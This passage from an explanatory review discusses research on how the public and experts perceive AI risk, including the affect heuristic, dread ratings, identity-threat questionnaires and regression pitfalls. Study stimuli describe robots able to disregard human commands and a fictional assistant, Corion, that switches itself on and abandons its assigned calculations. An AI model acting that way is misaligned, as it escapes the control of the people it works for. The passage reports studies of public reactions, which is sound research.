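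The public saw more risk and less benefit than the academics did. After Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, the public's averages were 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, and the academics' were 19 and 15. People who gave higher average risk ratings tended to give lower average benefit ratings, and this relationship was stronger among the public (a correlation of −0.64) than among the academics (−0.30). Squaring these correlations shows that the two ratings shared 41% of their variation among the public and 9% among the academics.

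The comparison appeared in a journal in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), but its first version dates from December 2024, so people gave their answers before then. An assessor shouldn't assume that either correlation is the same today.

The gap is too large to be an accident of sampling, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (−0.67 to −0.60 for the public and −0.45 to −0.12 for the academics). The public may judge AI by a general feeling while experts consider risks and benefits separately, but a negative correlation can arise in several other ways.

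Sometimes the risks and benefits of a technology are linked. An accurate translation program helps more patients than an inaccurate one and injures fewer. Suppose the translator believes the program makes a serious error on one sheet in fifty, and the pharmacist believes it does so on one in five thousand. The translator will rate its risk higher and its benefit lower than the pharmacist does, and both will have reasoned correctly from their beliefs. If members of the public disagree widely about how well AI works, while academics mostly agree, the public's ratings of risk and benefit will show a stronger negative correlation even if nobody bases a rating on feeling.

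The chance assignment of scenarios also adds to the correlation. One person's 15 scenarios might include several about war and hostile machines, while another's might be mostly about medicine. The first person will probably have a higher average risk rating and a lower average benefit rating, even if the two would have agreed about every scenario.

Some people tend to choose the high end of any scale, which raises their ratings of both risk and benefit and so moves the negative correlation between them closer to zero. If this habit was more common among the academics, it would make them look more discerning than they are. The academics answered in English and the public in German, which could also have affected how they used the scales. The median member of the public finished the whole survey in 9.8 minutes and the median academic in 9.5, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of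 the 75 scenario ratings.

The academics were not a representative sample of their field either. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 researchers, drawn from their own networks and from recent publications, invited them to pass the survey on, and received 119 usable responses. Researchers interested in public attitudes to AI were probably more likely to reply. The academics' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 in the public sample. Of the 119, 93 were men and 11 described their knowledge of AI as basic. If people of this kind hold similar views, their answers will vary less, and the correlation will be weaker however they reach their ratings.

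*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion paper by the same team on the German public alone, reports that average ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation across 71 scenarios in how positive or negative people found each one. This would be expected if all three ratings expressed the same feeling, but also if people sensibly thought that a development is good when it is useful and safe. No correlation of this sort, however strong, can distinguish between these explanations.

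### How much people dread AI

Another approach is to ask people directly about the qualities that make up dread. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) did this in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveying 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, in April 2025. The workers first rated the riskiness of seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing, online identity theft, internet browsing and generative AI. They then rated each hazard on five qualities belonging to dread and four belonging to the "unknown" factor, such as whether the risk is new and whether experts understand it.

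Generative AI was the only one of the seven that scored high on both factors, as the older research on nuclear power would lead one to expect. Yet the workers rated it and internet browsing as the *least* risky of the seven. They rated theft of online credentials, identity theft and malware as the riskiest, with averages close to the top of the scale, although their dread of these was only moderate.

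For each of the seven hazards, though, workers who gave it higher dread scores also tended to rate it as riskier, while scores on the unknown factor made little difference. This is compatible with the earlier result. If everybody rates identity theft at 6 or 7 and ratings of generative AI run from 2 to 5, the workers who dread AI most can be the ones who give it a 5, and it will still rank below identity theft.

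The wording probably contributed to the low rating for AI. "Identity theft" is a harm by definition, while "generative AI" is a tool, which Carbone and colleagues defined for the workers with examples such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E. A worker could reasonably dread where the technology is heading and still see little risk in using it to draft an email. Nobody in the study rated the risk of an AI system escaping human control, so we can't tell from its results whether people would call that risk low too.

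This dread scale, like the older ones, measures beliefs about a hazard as well as reactions to it. Only one of its five questions, whether the risk is "common" or "terrifying", clearly measures a feeling. The others cover control, the number of people exposed, deaths and voluntariness, so a correlation between this scale and risk ratings mixes the influence of feeling with ordinary reasoning about harm. Researchers could distinguish the two better by asking one question about how good or bad AI makes a person feel, and recording beliefs about deaths and control separately so that someone can check them.

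Low ratings need the same scrutiny as high ones. Carbone and colleagues also asked the workers how much at risk of cyber threats they were compared with others of the same age and IT skill. On average, both the IT staff and the other workers thought they were less at risk than their peers, and the IT staff were the more confident group. Since the workers were comparing themselves with people who knew as much as they did, their knowledge doesn't justify the lower ratings, though knowing a field may give people good reason for calm in general.

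### Do doom headlines colour everything?

If people judge AI by one general feeling, then frightening them about one danger should raise their ratings of the others too. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three relevant experiments, conducted with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi were studying a different worry, common among critics of AI companies, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does through bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

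Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great the impact would be.

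The doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These shifts are modest, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range.

The effects on present harms were smaller and less consistent. In the table, "clear" means the result remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. Without that correction, a few results out of dozens would look significant by chance.

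| Rating of present harms after doom headlines | Experiment | Change | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (5-point scale) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (5-point scale) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood (10-point scale) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (10-point scale) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (10-point scale) | Second | −0.42 | Just short |
| Impact (10-point scale) | Third | +0.11 | No |

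The 0.42-point fall for impact, the only one that came close to being clear, would have supported the critics. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such fall, so Hoes and Gilardi conclude there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

The affect heuristic also gets little support. Five of the six changes are in the direction it predicts, but they are small, and the only clear one has another explanation. Participants who read that AI might overpower humanity learned that some people consider it extremely powerful, and a very powerful technology could plausibly also take people's jobs. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that their "capability" question mixed up how likely a harm was with how big it would be, so they added the separate questions.

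Their results also suggest a limit of rating scales. Participants rated the impact of existential outcomes about as high as that of present harms such as bias and job losses, though hardly anyone can believe that the end of humanity would have no more impact than a rise in unemployment. People seem to have used the top of the ten-point scale for anything very bad, which left no room to rate existential outcomes higher.

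### A test with one-sided information

An assessor can measure how far feeling drives risk ratings of a particular AI system by adapting the Oregon experiment. The assessor gives one group information about the system's benefits only, gives another group something irrelevant, and checks whether the first group rates the risk lower. Stressing high benefits is better than stressing low ones, because low-benefit texts did not change risk ratings in the replication and the assessor would learn very little if they failed again.

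In a hypothetical example, a hospital chain surveys 4,000 patients about the translation program and randomly assigns them to four groups of 1,000. Two groups read a page about the program's benefits. The program covers 60 languages and produces a sheet in two minutes, and patients can take copies home for their relatives. The page does not mention errors. The other two groups read a page of the same length about hospital parking. One benefits group and one parking group also learn that an independent audit found serious errors in 5 of every 10,000 sheets. All the patients then rate the program's risk from 1 to 10.

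| Average risk rating (hypothetical) | Parking page | Benefits page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who don't know the audit result | 6.5 | 5.9 | −0.6 |
| Patients who know the audit result | 5.8 | 5.5 | −0.3 |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, each difference has a margin of error of about ±0.18 points, so neither is likely to be due to chance. With 200 patients in each group, the margin would be about ±0.4 points, and the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

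The drop of 0.6 looks like the affect heuristic at work, but it has an innocent explanation. Readers may infer safety from benefit. Suppose a patient starts out thinking it equally likely that the program is good, with 1 serious error in 10,000 sheets, or poor, with 10. Her expected error rate is the average of the two, 5.5. She then reads that the hospitals use the program in 60 languages. She reckons that they would be twice as likely to expand a good program as a poor one, so she now puts the chance that it is good at two thirds:

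(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 10) = 4 errors in 10,000 sheets

Her estimate has fallen by more than a quarter, although she feels nothing about the program. She has treated a fact about its use as evidence about its safety, and she may be right to.

The audit is meant to address this, because patients who know and believe the error rate have little left to infer from the number of languages. In the example, the drop shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, which suggests that about half of the original drop came from inference. The split is rough, because people who have a firm number may also rely less on their feelings.

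Net riskiness could account for some of the remaining 0.3, if patients are rating how bad the program is on balance. To check, the assessor can also ask them to estimate how many of 10,000 patients who receive a translated sheet will be seriously harmed by an error. Shorter waiting times should not change that estimate, because it covers only harm. If the benefits page lowers the rating but not the estimate, it has probably changed what patients mean by their rating, not how much harm they expect. If the estimate also falls among people who already know the error rate, feeling is the more likely explanation.

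If it does, asking one more question gives a rough estimate of how much feeling affects the rating. Suppose all the patients also rate their feeling about the program from −5 to +5, and the benefits page raises the average by 1 point among those who know the audit result. Each 1-point improvement in feeling then goes with a 0.3-point drop in the risk rating. By this estimate, a patient whose feeling is 4 points worse than average would rate the risk about 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points higher for that reason alone. This assumes that the page affects ratings only through feeling, and that a 4-point difference in feeling has four times the effect of a 1-point difference. Neither assumption is safe, so the 1.2 can help show whether feeling matters a little or a lot, but it is too rough to subtract from anyone's answer.

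The test applies to groups, so it would be a mistake to give the translator the benefits page and ask her to rate the risk again. One person's ratings drift for many reasons, and in the Oregon experiment about a fifth of the relevant ratings moved in the wrong direction.

Hoes and Gilardi already have data for something close to it, because one of their groups read only about AI's benefits. Their article concentrates on the doom headlines, but the data are public, so anyone can compare the benefits group's risk ratings with the control group's. The comparison would be less clean than the hospital example, because people who read about AI's benefits also learn how powerful it is.

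The same experiment can measure unfounded reassurance. A sales brochure for a translation program is a benefits-only text, and a hospital manager who reads several may come to feel that the program is safe without having seen any error rates.

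## Measuring threats to human distinctiveness and status

The experiment with the benefits page can show that feelings push patients' risk ratings up or down, but not what the feelings are about. Two hospital translators might dislike the program equally, one because she expects to lose her job to it and the other because it writes condolence letters as well as a person does. To tell these reasons apart, an assessor has to ask about each kind of threat separately. Psychologists have questionnaires for this, and they adapted many of the questions from research on prejudice.

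### From immigrants to robots

Intergroup threat theory, which the psychologist Walter Stephan and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, traces people's hostility towards other groups to the threats they think those groups pose. The distinction between realistic threats and symbolic, or identity, threats comes from this theory. A man who expects immigrants to undercut his wages perceives a realistic threat, while a neighbour who is upset to hear another language in the bakery perceives a symbolic one. The theory is about perceptions, so it applies whether or not immigration actually lowers wages.

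Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, adapted questions that researchers had asked about ethnic and national groups to ask about robots. Their 311 American participants watched a four-minute video, made to look like a documentary, that included an interview with one of two robots. One was an android with skin and hair, made to look like its own engineer. The other was NAO, which has a head and limbs but is clearly not human. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform people at tennis, weightlifting, chess and problem-solving. The others heard only that the robots could do these things. All participants then rated robots in general on separate scales for realistic threat and identity threat.

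Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten studied threats to distinctiveness in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016). Earlier studies had found that people react badly when another human group becomes too much like their own, and the researchers predicted the same reaction to robots. They showed each of 182 Italians photographs of one type of robot, either mechanical robots, humanoids with visible machinery, or androids built to look exactly like people. Participants rated how much damage that type might do to humans and their identity. On a seven-point scale, androids averaged 3.23, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19. The order was as predicted, but even the androids' average was below the neutral point of 4, meaning that participants on average disagreed that they were damaging. In a second study, 51 psychology students saw all three types, and the androids averaged 4.16, just above neutral.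 The students also tended to rate robots as more damaging if they thought those robots blurred the line between people and machines.

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, varied the robots' obedience instead of their looks. American viewers saw either robots that could supposedly disregard human commands or robots that could only follow them. The robots that could disregard commands raised both realistic and identity threat and made people more opposed to robotics research. Both threats helped to statistically explain the opposition, and realistic threat was often the stronger of the two.

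It would be a mistake to file all of that under psychology. A machine that can ignore an order to stop is more dangerous, other things being equal, than one that can't, so viewers who saw a greater threat to safety were responding to a hazard signal. (Experiments that vary a machine's autonomy separately from its apparent ability to feel are better at pulling the two reactions apart.)

### What people may mean when they agree

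The scales consist of statements that people agree or disagree with, and most of the statements leave room for more than one reason.

| Statement | What it is meant to measure | Another reason to agree |
|---|---|---|
| "In the long run, robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing" | Realistic threat (Yogeeswaran and colleagues) | Androids give the person the creeps |
| "Technological advancements in the area of robotics are threatening to human uniqueness" | Identity threat (Yogeeswaran and colleagues) | Machines now do things that only people used to do, and the person doesn't mind |
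| "This type of robot blurs the boundaries between human beings and machines" | Distinctiveness threat (Ferrari and colleagues) | The android in the photograph is hard to tell from a man |
| "The robot could easily be used for evil" | Damage to humans and their identity (Ferrari and colleagues) | A machine that passes for a person would be useful to a fraudster |

People who agree that an android blurs the boundaries between human beings and machines notice a resemblance, but they may not feel threatened by it. An engineer who built the android, for example, would probably agree with pride. To find out whether the resemblance threatens people, an assessor has to add a question such as "How much does that bother you?"

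The damage scale has a different fault, which is that it mixes several fears. Its four statements cover the value of human existence, relations between people, the use of robots for evil, and robots gaining control over humans, so somebody who scores high could be worried about dignity, fraud or a robot takeover. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found that the fears were correlated and that each statement gave a similar pattern of results. The mixture also makes their explanation partly circular. They say people think androids damage humans and their identity because androids blur the human–machine line, but the statement that robots "lessen the value of human existence" is already close to a complaint about that blurring.

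### Two threats or one?

Two questionnaires meant to measure different things have *discriminant validity* if they actually do so. The simplest check is the correlation between people's scores on the two. Yogeeswaran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between realistic and identity threat.

The true figure is probably higher, because careless or arbitrary answers weaken any correlation. A scale's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from such random error. It was about 0.82 for realistic threat and 0.91 for identity threat, and dividing by the square root of their product estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

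0.65 / √(0.82 × 0.91) = 0.75

Researchers often start to doubt that two scales are distinct when this figure passes about 0.85. At 0.75, the two scales share a little over half of their variation, so they aren't interchangeable. But few people will score very high on one and very low on the other, and those people would be the most useful for telling the effects apart.

A stricter test is whether anything changes one score without changing the other. The average scores from the same experiment, on seven-point scales, suggest that the android did not do this.

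| What viewers heard about the robots | Threat | After the android | After NAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| They outperform people | Realistic | 4.88 | 4.25 |
| They outperform people | Identity | 4.56 | 3.65 |
| No comparison with people | Realistic | 4.33 | 4.49 |
| No comparison with people | Identity | 3.87 | 3.74 |

The android raised both scores by half a standard deviation or slightly more when viewers heard that robots outperform people, but made no clear difference to either score when they heard no comparison. The two robots gave the same interview in the same voice, and 85 other people in a pilot study had rated them about equally capable. So a humanlike face raised ratings of the threat to jobs and safety even though the robots' alleged abilities were the same. The face may have unsettled viewers and affected all their answers, or they may have reasonably inferred that a robot with a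 human face could also take the jobs of receptionists and carers.

A general bad feeling could raise scores for both realistic and symbolic threat, much as the affect heuristic links ratings of risk to ratings of benefit. Gabbiadini, Dimitri and colleagues (2023), in *Does ChatGPT Pose a Threat to Human Identity?*, found that people who encountered ChatGPT's command of language reported more negative emotions than a control group did, and that those emotions predicted how far people saw the chatbot as each kind of threat. This result would fit if the feeling came first, but people who already believed that chatbots would take their jobs would also feel worse after seeing a good one.

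Some AI threat scales don't try to separate the two threats. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence*, translated a questionnaire on how threatening people find AI in lending, hiring and medicine. Each field has questions about AI that recognises things, recommends, decides and predicts. Earlier respondents in the West had distinguished these four functions, but Cai and colleagues found only one factor in two Chinese samples of 654 and 1,483 people.

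The questions Cai and colleagues used vary what the AI does but not what it threatens, so their single-factor result doesn't establish that threat is a single feeling, even in China. One person may rate hiring software as very threatening because it could reject her unfairly, and another because he thinks only humans should judge humans, but both get the same score. The statistical support for a single factor is also limited, because the model scored between 0.116 and 0.121 on a common measure of misfit for which Cai and colleagues set a maximum of 0.08.

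In their data, the correlation between AI threat and general anxiety was only 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the field, so anxiety shared less than 4% of its variation with the threat scores. General anxiety was therefore not the main reason these people felt threatened by AI.

The same problem can arise between a threat scale and the attitude it is supposed to explain. *Authentic impediments* (Mays, 2024) found that the belief that robots threaten human identity was among the strongest predictors of "robophobia", while the robots' traits had no significant effect. This link is weaker evidence that the belief explains the fear if people who fear robots will agree with almost any negative statement about them.

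Questionnaires also differ in how broad a threat they measure. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate with AI* (Yan, 2026) treats threat to human uniqueness as narrower than symbolic threat. Someone who objects on religious grounds to a chatbot hearing confessions may not care whether machines resemble people. In the paper's last study, 178 Chinese participants saw robots that varied in how humanlike they were and said how willing they would be to work with them. The more threat to uniqueness participants reported, the less willing they were to work with the more humanlike robots relative to the others. But Yan asked about threat after asking about willingness, so some participants may have reported a threat to explain the answers they had just given.

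An assessor can improve on correlations by giving the scales to groups that should differ on one threat but not the other. The hospital could survey its working translators and its retired ones. The retired translators have no job to lose, but they spent their careers on the same skill and may be just as proud of it. If the scales measure separate threats, the retired group should score lower on realistic threat and about the same on threats to distinctiveness and rank. If the retired group scores lower on both, the scales are probably measuring the same thing.

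### Changing the definition of a human being

Researchers can see signs that people feel threatened even when people don't admit it. For example, people may change their idea of what makes someone human so that it still excludes machines.

In *The AI Effect* (2023), a set of five studies with 5,111 participants, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University tested whether learning about AI changes which attributes people consider essential to being human. They listed ten attributes that people think AI shares with humans, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that people think it lacks, such as humour, morality and love. Simmons (2023) describes the main experiment in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* Of about 800 people, half read an article on the AI revolution and half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. All then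 rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that AI supposedly lacks. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate logic and the other shared attributes lower, but they didn't.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports nearly the opposite result. Its three experiments, with 920 people in China, were about *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and act. In the first, 240 people read that robots such as ChatGPT have a remarkable level of agency, read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner have very little, or read nothing. They then rated the importance of seven abilities, including planning, thought and communication. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.65 after reading about capable robots, 5.20 after reading about limited ones and 5.01 after reading nothing. So participants rated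 agency as less important when they had read that machines shared it. In the second experiment, participants did not rate the capacity to feel as more important.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* explains the contrast by which attributes the studies used and which groups they compared. Santoro and Monin's shared list included computation and detecting sounds, which people had long associated with machines and may never have thought essential to humans. In the second Chinese experiment, both groups had just read about robots, which may already have raised their ratings of the capacity to feel as far as they would go.

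The wording of the questions is another likely reason. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute is to being human, whereas the Chinese participants were asked whether an ability is more essential "for humans versus robots", on a scale with robots at one end and humans at the other. A person who has just read that robots plan and communicate superbly might answer closer to the robot end because she has learned something about robots, even if her idea of humanity hasn't changed.

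The evidence that a sense of threat causes the change is also weak. In the third Chinese experiment, 330 people read either that robots' behaviour shows humanlike agency or that it does not. The first version raised distinctiveness threat by 1.64 points on a seven-point scale, a very large shift, but its effect on how important people considered agency was small and only just statistically significant.

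A third response is to think less of people, without trying to defend the line between humans and machines. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill found that when AI shows social and emotional skills, people credit it with a more humanlike mind and then come to see actual people, including employees, as more like the machine.

None of these studies measured whether participants thought AI was dangerous, so they can't show whether redefining humanity raises or lowers estimates of risk. The findings may also be out of date. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether regular users of such tools still feel threatened.

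### Fear for a profession

A translator may care a good deal about what separates translators from machines without caring what separates humans in general from them. The largest study of AI in particular occupations is *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 500 people in each country about AI as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Fear was relatively high in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and low in Turkey, Japan and China.

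Dong and colleagues asked people which psychological traits each occupation needs and how far AI could have them. People feared AI more in an occupation when they saw a bigger mismatch between the traits needed and those AI could have. For example, someone who thinks a judge has to be fair, and doubts that AI could be, tends to be more afraid of AI judges.

This finding counts against the view that fear of AI comes from wounded human pride. If people mainly feared losing their distinctiveness, they would most fear an AI with every trait a good judge needs. The mismatch suggests instead that they expect AI to do the job badly, which is a claim about hazard that could be checked by comparing verdicts. The finding doesn't rule pride out, because people who feel threatened may be the ones who insist that a machine could never be fair. But a high score for fear of AI judges shouldn't count as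 a sign of identity threat without further evidence.

The people in that survey were mostly judging other people's jobs. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Mirbabaie, Brünker and colleagues (2021) studied how AI affects employees' view of themselves. They built on earlier work that defined the identity threat posed by information technology as "the anticipation of harm to an individual's self-beliefs". They identified changes to a person's work, loss of status, and how far the person sees using AI as part of who they are as the three central predictors of this threat.

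Two of the three concern things that could happen at work. If the doctors stop asking for the translator by name, she has lost status, and it would be odd to call her belief that she has lost it a bias. The researchers also disagree about how to classify status. Mirbabaie and colleagues treat its loss as a cause of identity threat, while Yan counts a threat to status as a realistic threat, along with threats to jobs, safety and resources. Given the same answers, a study that follows Yan could conclude that realistic threat drives opposition to AI, while a study that follows Mirbabaie and colleagues would conclude that identity threat does.

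An assessor can avoid the quarrel by asking about the event, the feeling and the money in separate questions:

- How many times last month did a doctor ask for you by name?
- How much does it bother you when the doctors go to the program first?
- What do you expect to earn in two years' time?

The hospital's records could confirm her answer to the first question and, eventually, the third. Only she can answer the second.

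### Why "controlling for" hazard beliefs can mislead

An assessor with separate scores for hazard belief and identity threat can use regression to estimate how each score relates to an outcome while holding the other fixed. Researchers call this "controlling for" hazard beliefs when they want to isolate the effect of identity threat, and it can fail badly. The assessor may wrongly conclude that identity threat causes some of the support for banning AI because it still predicts that support among people with the same hazard beliefs.

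Imagine a population in which people support a ban only because they believe AI is dangerous. Those who believe it also tend to feel their identity threatened, but the feeling has no effect of its own on their support. Suppose hazard belief has a correlation of 0.6 with identity threat and 0.6 with support for the ban. Identity threat then has a correlation with support of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, all of it due to hazard belief. If the assessor could measure everything perfectly, the regression would give identity threat a standardized coefficient of zero, as it should:

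(0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0

Now suppose that the hazard questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, which is ordinary for a short one. Random error shrinks both of its correlations by a factor of √0.7, from 0.6 to about 0.502, and leaves the 0.36 alone. The coefficient for identity threat becomes

(0.36 − 0.502 × 0.502) / (1 − 0.502²) = 0.14

With a standardized coefficient of 0.14, people who score one standard deviation higher on identity threat seem to be 0.14 standard deviations more in favour of a ban than others with the same hazard score, but none of this effect is real.

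A regression can attribute support for a ban to identity threat when it actually comes from hazard beliefs, because people with the same hazard score don't all hold the same hazard belief. Two respondents may both score 5 out of 7 when their actual beliefs would put one at 6 and the other at 4. The one who belongs at 6 is more likely to support the ban and also more likely to feel threatened. Her identity threat score therefore contains information about her hazard belief that the hazard questionnaire didn't capture.

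| Reliability of the hazard questionnaire | False coefficient for identity threat |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |

A larger sample would not remove the false effect. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error around 0.14 would be about ±0.06, so the effect would look well established, and with 10,000 it would look even more certain.

The error can also lead the assessor to conclude that people are responding to evidence of danger when they aren't. Suppose support for the ban comes entirely from identity threat, and the identity questionnaire is the one with a reliability of 0.7. The false 0.14 then appears for hazard belief. In general, part of the effect of the score with more random error is wrongly attributed to the score with less.

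Suppose that feeling threatened makes people believe AI is dangerous, and that this belief then makes them support a ban. The correlations could again be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36, and the regression would again give identity threat a coefficient of zero, even though here it indirectly causes support for the ban. This happens because the regression holds hazard belief fixed, and the feeling affects support only through that belief. Even with perfect questionnaires, no analysis of those three correlations can distinguish this population from the first one.

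The published figures from the android experiment show how much the correction for random error can matter. Support for robotics research had a correlation of −0.45 with realistic threat and −0.30 with identity threat. Putting those figures and the 0.65 correlation between the two threats into the same formula gives identity threat a coefficient of about −0.01, so it seems to add nothing once realistic threat is held fixed. Correcting all three correlations for random error changes the coefficient to about +0.15, which would mean that people who felt their uniqueness threatened were slightly more in favour of the research than others with the same realistic threat. With about 300 participants, neither coefficient is clearly different from zero. The second is too uncertain to support a theory, but reporting only the first would overstate how much the data can establish.

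Adjusting for reliability is still worthwhile, but it corrects only for random error in the answers to the questions asked. A hazard questionnaire that asks about jobs and safety but not fraud will miss part of what people believe, however consistently they answer it, and the effect of those unmeasured beliefs can also be wrongly attributed to identity threat. Asking for probabilities of several specific harms, as in the translator's entry about the blood thinner, helps because it leaves fewer beliefs about hazards unmeasured.

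### The 2016 election

Political scientists and sociologists have already had this argument about a different kind of threat. For *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), Diana Mutz used surveys of the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. Changes in people's own finances were a poor predictor of who moved towards Donald Trump. Their views on trade, immigration and China were a better one, and Mutz took these views as signs that members of dominant groups felt their standing was under threat at home and in the world.

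Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) and objected that the same views can express economic interests. A machinist who wants tariffs on Chinese goods may resent China's rise, or may want the factory to stay open. Morgan concluded that Mutz's single 2016 survey couldn't show which motive mattered more, and that the repeated surveys were consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status. Mutz replied that people's opinions on trade have little to do with their own finances.

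Mutz is right that a voter's finances are a poor guide to their views on trade, but those views can also reflect worries about their town's economy or their children's prospects. Morgan's objection to the title therefore seems sound. "Status threat, not economic hardship" requires a measure of status threat that economic worries don't affect, and opinions on trade are not such a measure.

The two scholars had the same survey responses but disagreed about what the questions measured. Surveys on AI can lead to the same disagreement. A person who agrees that "AI companies are making people like me irrelevant" may mean that they are losing respect or that they are losing income, and researchers can't use statistics to separate these meanings if the question didn't distinguish them.

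### When a threatened identity is reassuring

The studies of robots mostly treat threat as a reason for opposing machines. Ferrari and colleagues wanted to understand the "psychological barriers" to social robots, and Dong and colleagues say that while some fears of AI are legitimate, others may hold back a beneficial technology. Researchers with that aim naturally look for threatened people among the opponents, though some threatened people will be among the unconcerned.

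In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered an objection he called "heads in the sand", which holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't exist. He wrote that people seldom say this so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the question. He said it was likely to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more highly than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. Turing thought the argument too weak to need refuting and suggested consolation instead.

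Monin heard something similar when AI programs began to beat people at games and other tasks. Simmons reports that people said of each advance that it wasn't real intelligence, "just mimicry and pattern matching". They may be right about how the programs work, but that doesn't help in judging a risk. A translation program without real intelligence can still omit a "not" from a dosing instruction or replace a human translator.

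If identity threat raises some people's ratings of AI risk and leads others to deny the risk, the two effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose that 100 people feel their identity threatened, and that the feeling adds 2 points to the risk ratings of 50 of them and subtracts 2 points from the ratings of the other 50. Their average will be the same as that of people who don't feel threatened. A regression would show no effect of identity threat, although the threat distorted all 100 ratings. A wider spread of ratings among threatened people than among others would be a sign of this.

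An assessor can also ask people what they think a system can do before asking how dangerous it is. The translator's colleague says that no machine could ever really translate. The assessor can ask him how many of 100 dosing sheets the program would translate correctly, then have two qualified translators mark its translations without knowing who or what produced them. If he says 40 and they mark 97 as correct, he has underestimated the program, and his answers about status and pride may help explain why.

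A man who wrongly believes that the program botches 60 sheets in 100 should be terrified for the patients, even if he feels sure that his job is safe. If an assessor asked him only whether "AI is dangerous", he might say yes or no, depending on whether he was thinking of the patients or his job.

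## Experiments that separate the dangerous from the unsettling

People who feel threatened by AI also tend to think it is dangerous, and an assessor can't determine why from questionnaires, partly because unsettling and dangerous features often occur together. The AI systems that most resemble people, because they converse, plan and seem to have moods, are often the ones that act with the least supervision. Someone who dislikes such a system may be reacting to the resemblance, the lack of supervision or both.

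Researchers can separate the effects of danger from those of unsettling features by writing the descriptions that participants judge. Suppose they invent a hospital program that either waits for a nurse's approval or acts without it, and that either speaks in a human voice or prints text. Each participant reads one of the four possible descriptions, chosen at random. About half of the people in both the voice group and the text group therefore read that the program waits for approval, so if the voice group worries more, the approval rule can't be the reason.

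Random assignment also spreads proud, anxious and well-informed people about evenly across the groups, along with unmeasured traits. It therefore avoids the false effects that badly measured hazard beliefs can create in a regression. But it can't guarantee that a description changes only the belief it was meant to change. For example, if a program is described as having a human voice, some readers might assume that it also makes its own decisions.

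### An assistant that enjoys a breeze

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults, designed to separate autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze entered the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The non-autonomous version stayed off until someone turned it on. Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze in the sentient version and nothing in the non-sentient version.

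Participants then rated how autonomous and how sentient Corion was. They also used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with three statements about harm from AI in general, such as that it "may be harmful to future generations of people".

The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table gives the effects on perceived harm in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings spread around their average.

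| Experiment | People | What varied | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 254 | Autonomy | +0.28 | Not tested |
| Second | 256 | Sentience | Not tested | +0.32 |
| Third | 741 | Both | +0.24 | None clear |
| Fourth | 1,451 | Both | +0.11 | None clear |

An effect in these units is called Cohen's *d*. The first experiment's effect of 0.28 is about half a point on the seven-point scale. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would give the higher harm rating about 58% of the time. For the fourth experiment's effect of 0.11, the figure is 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

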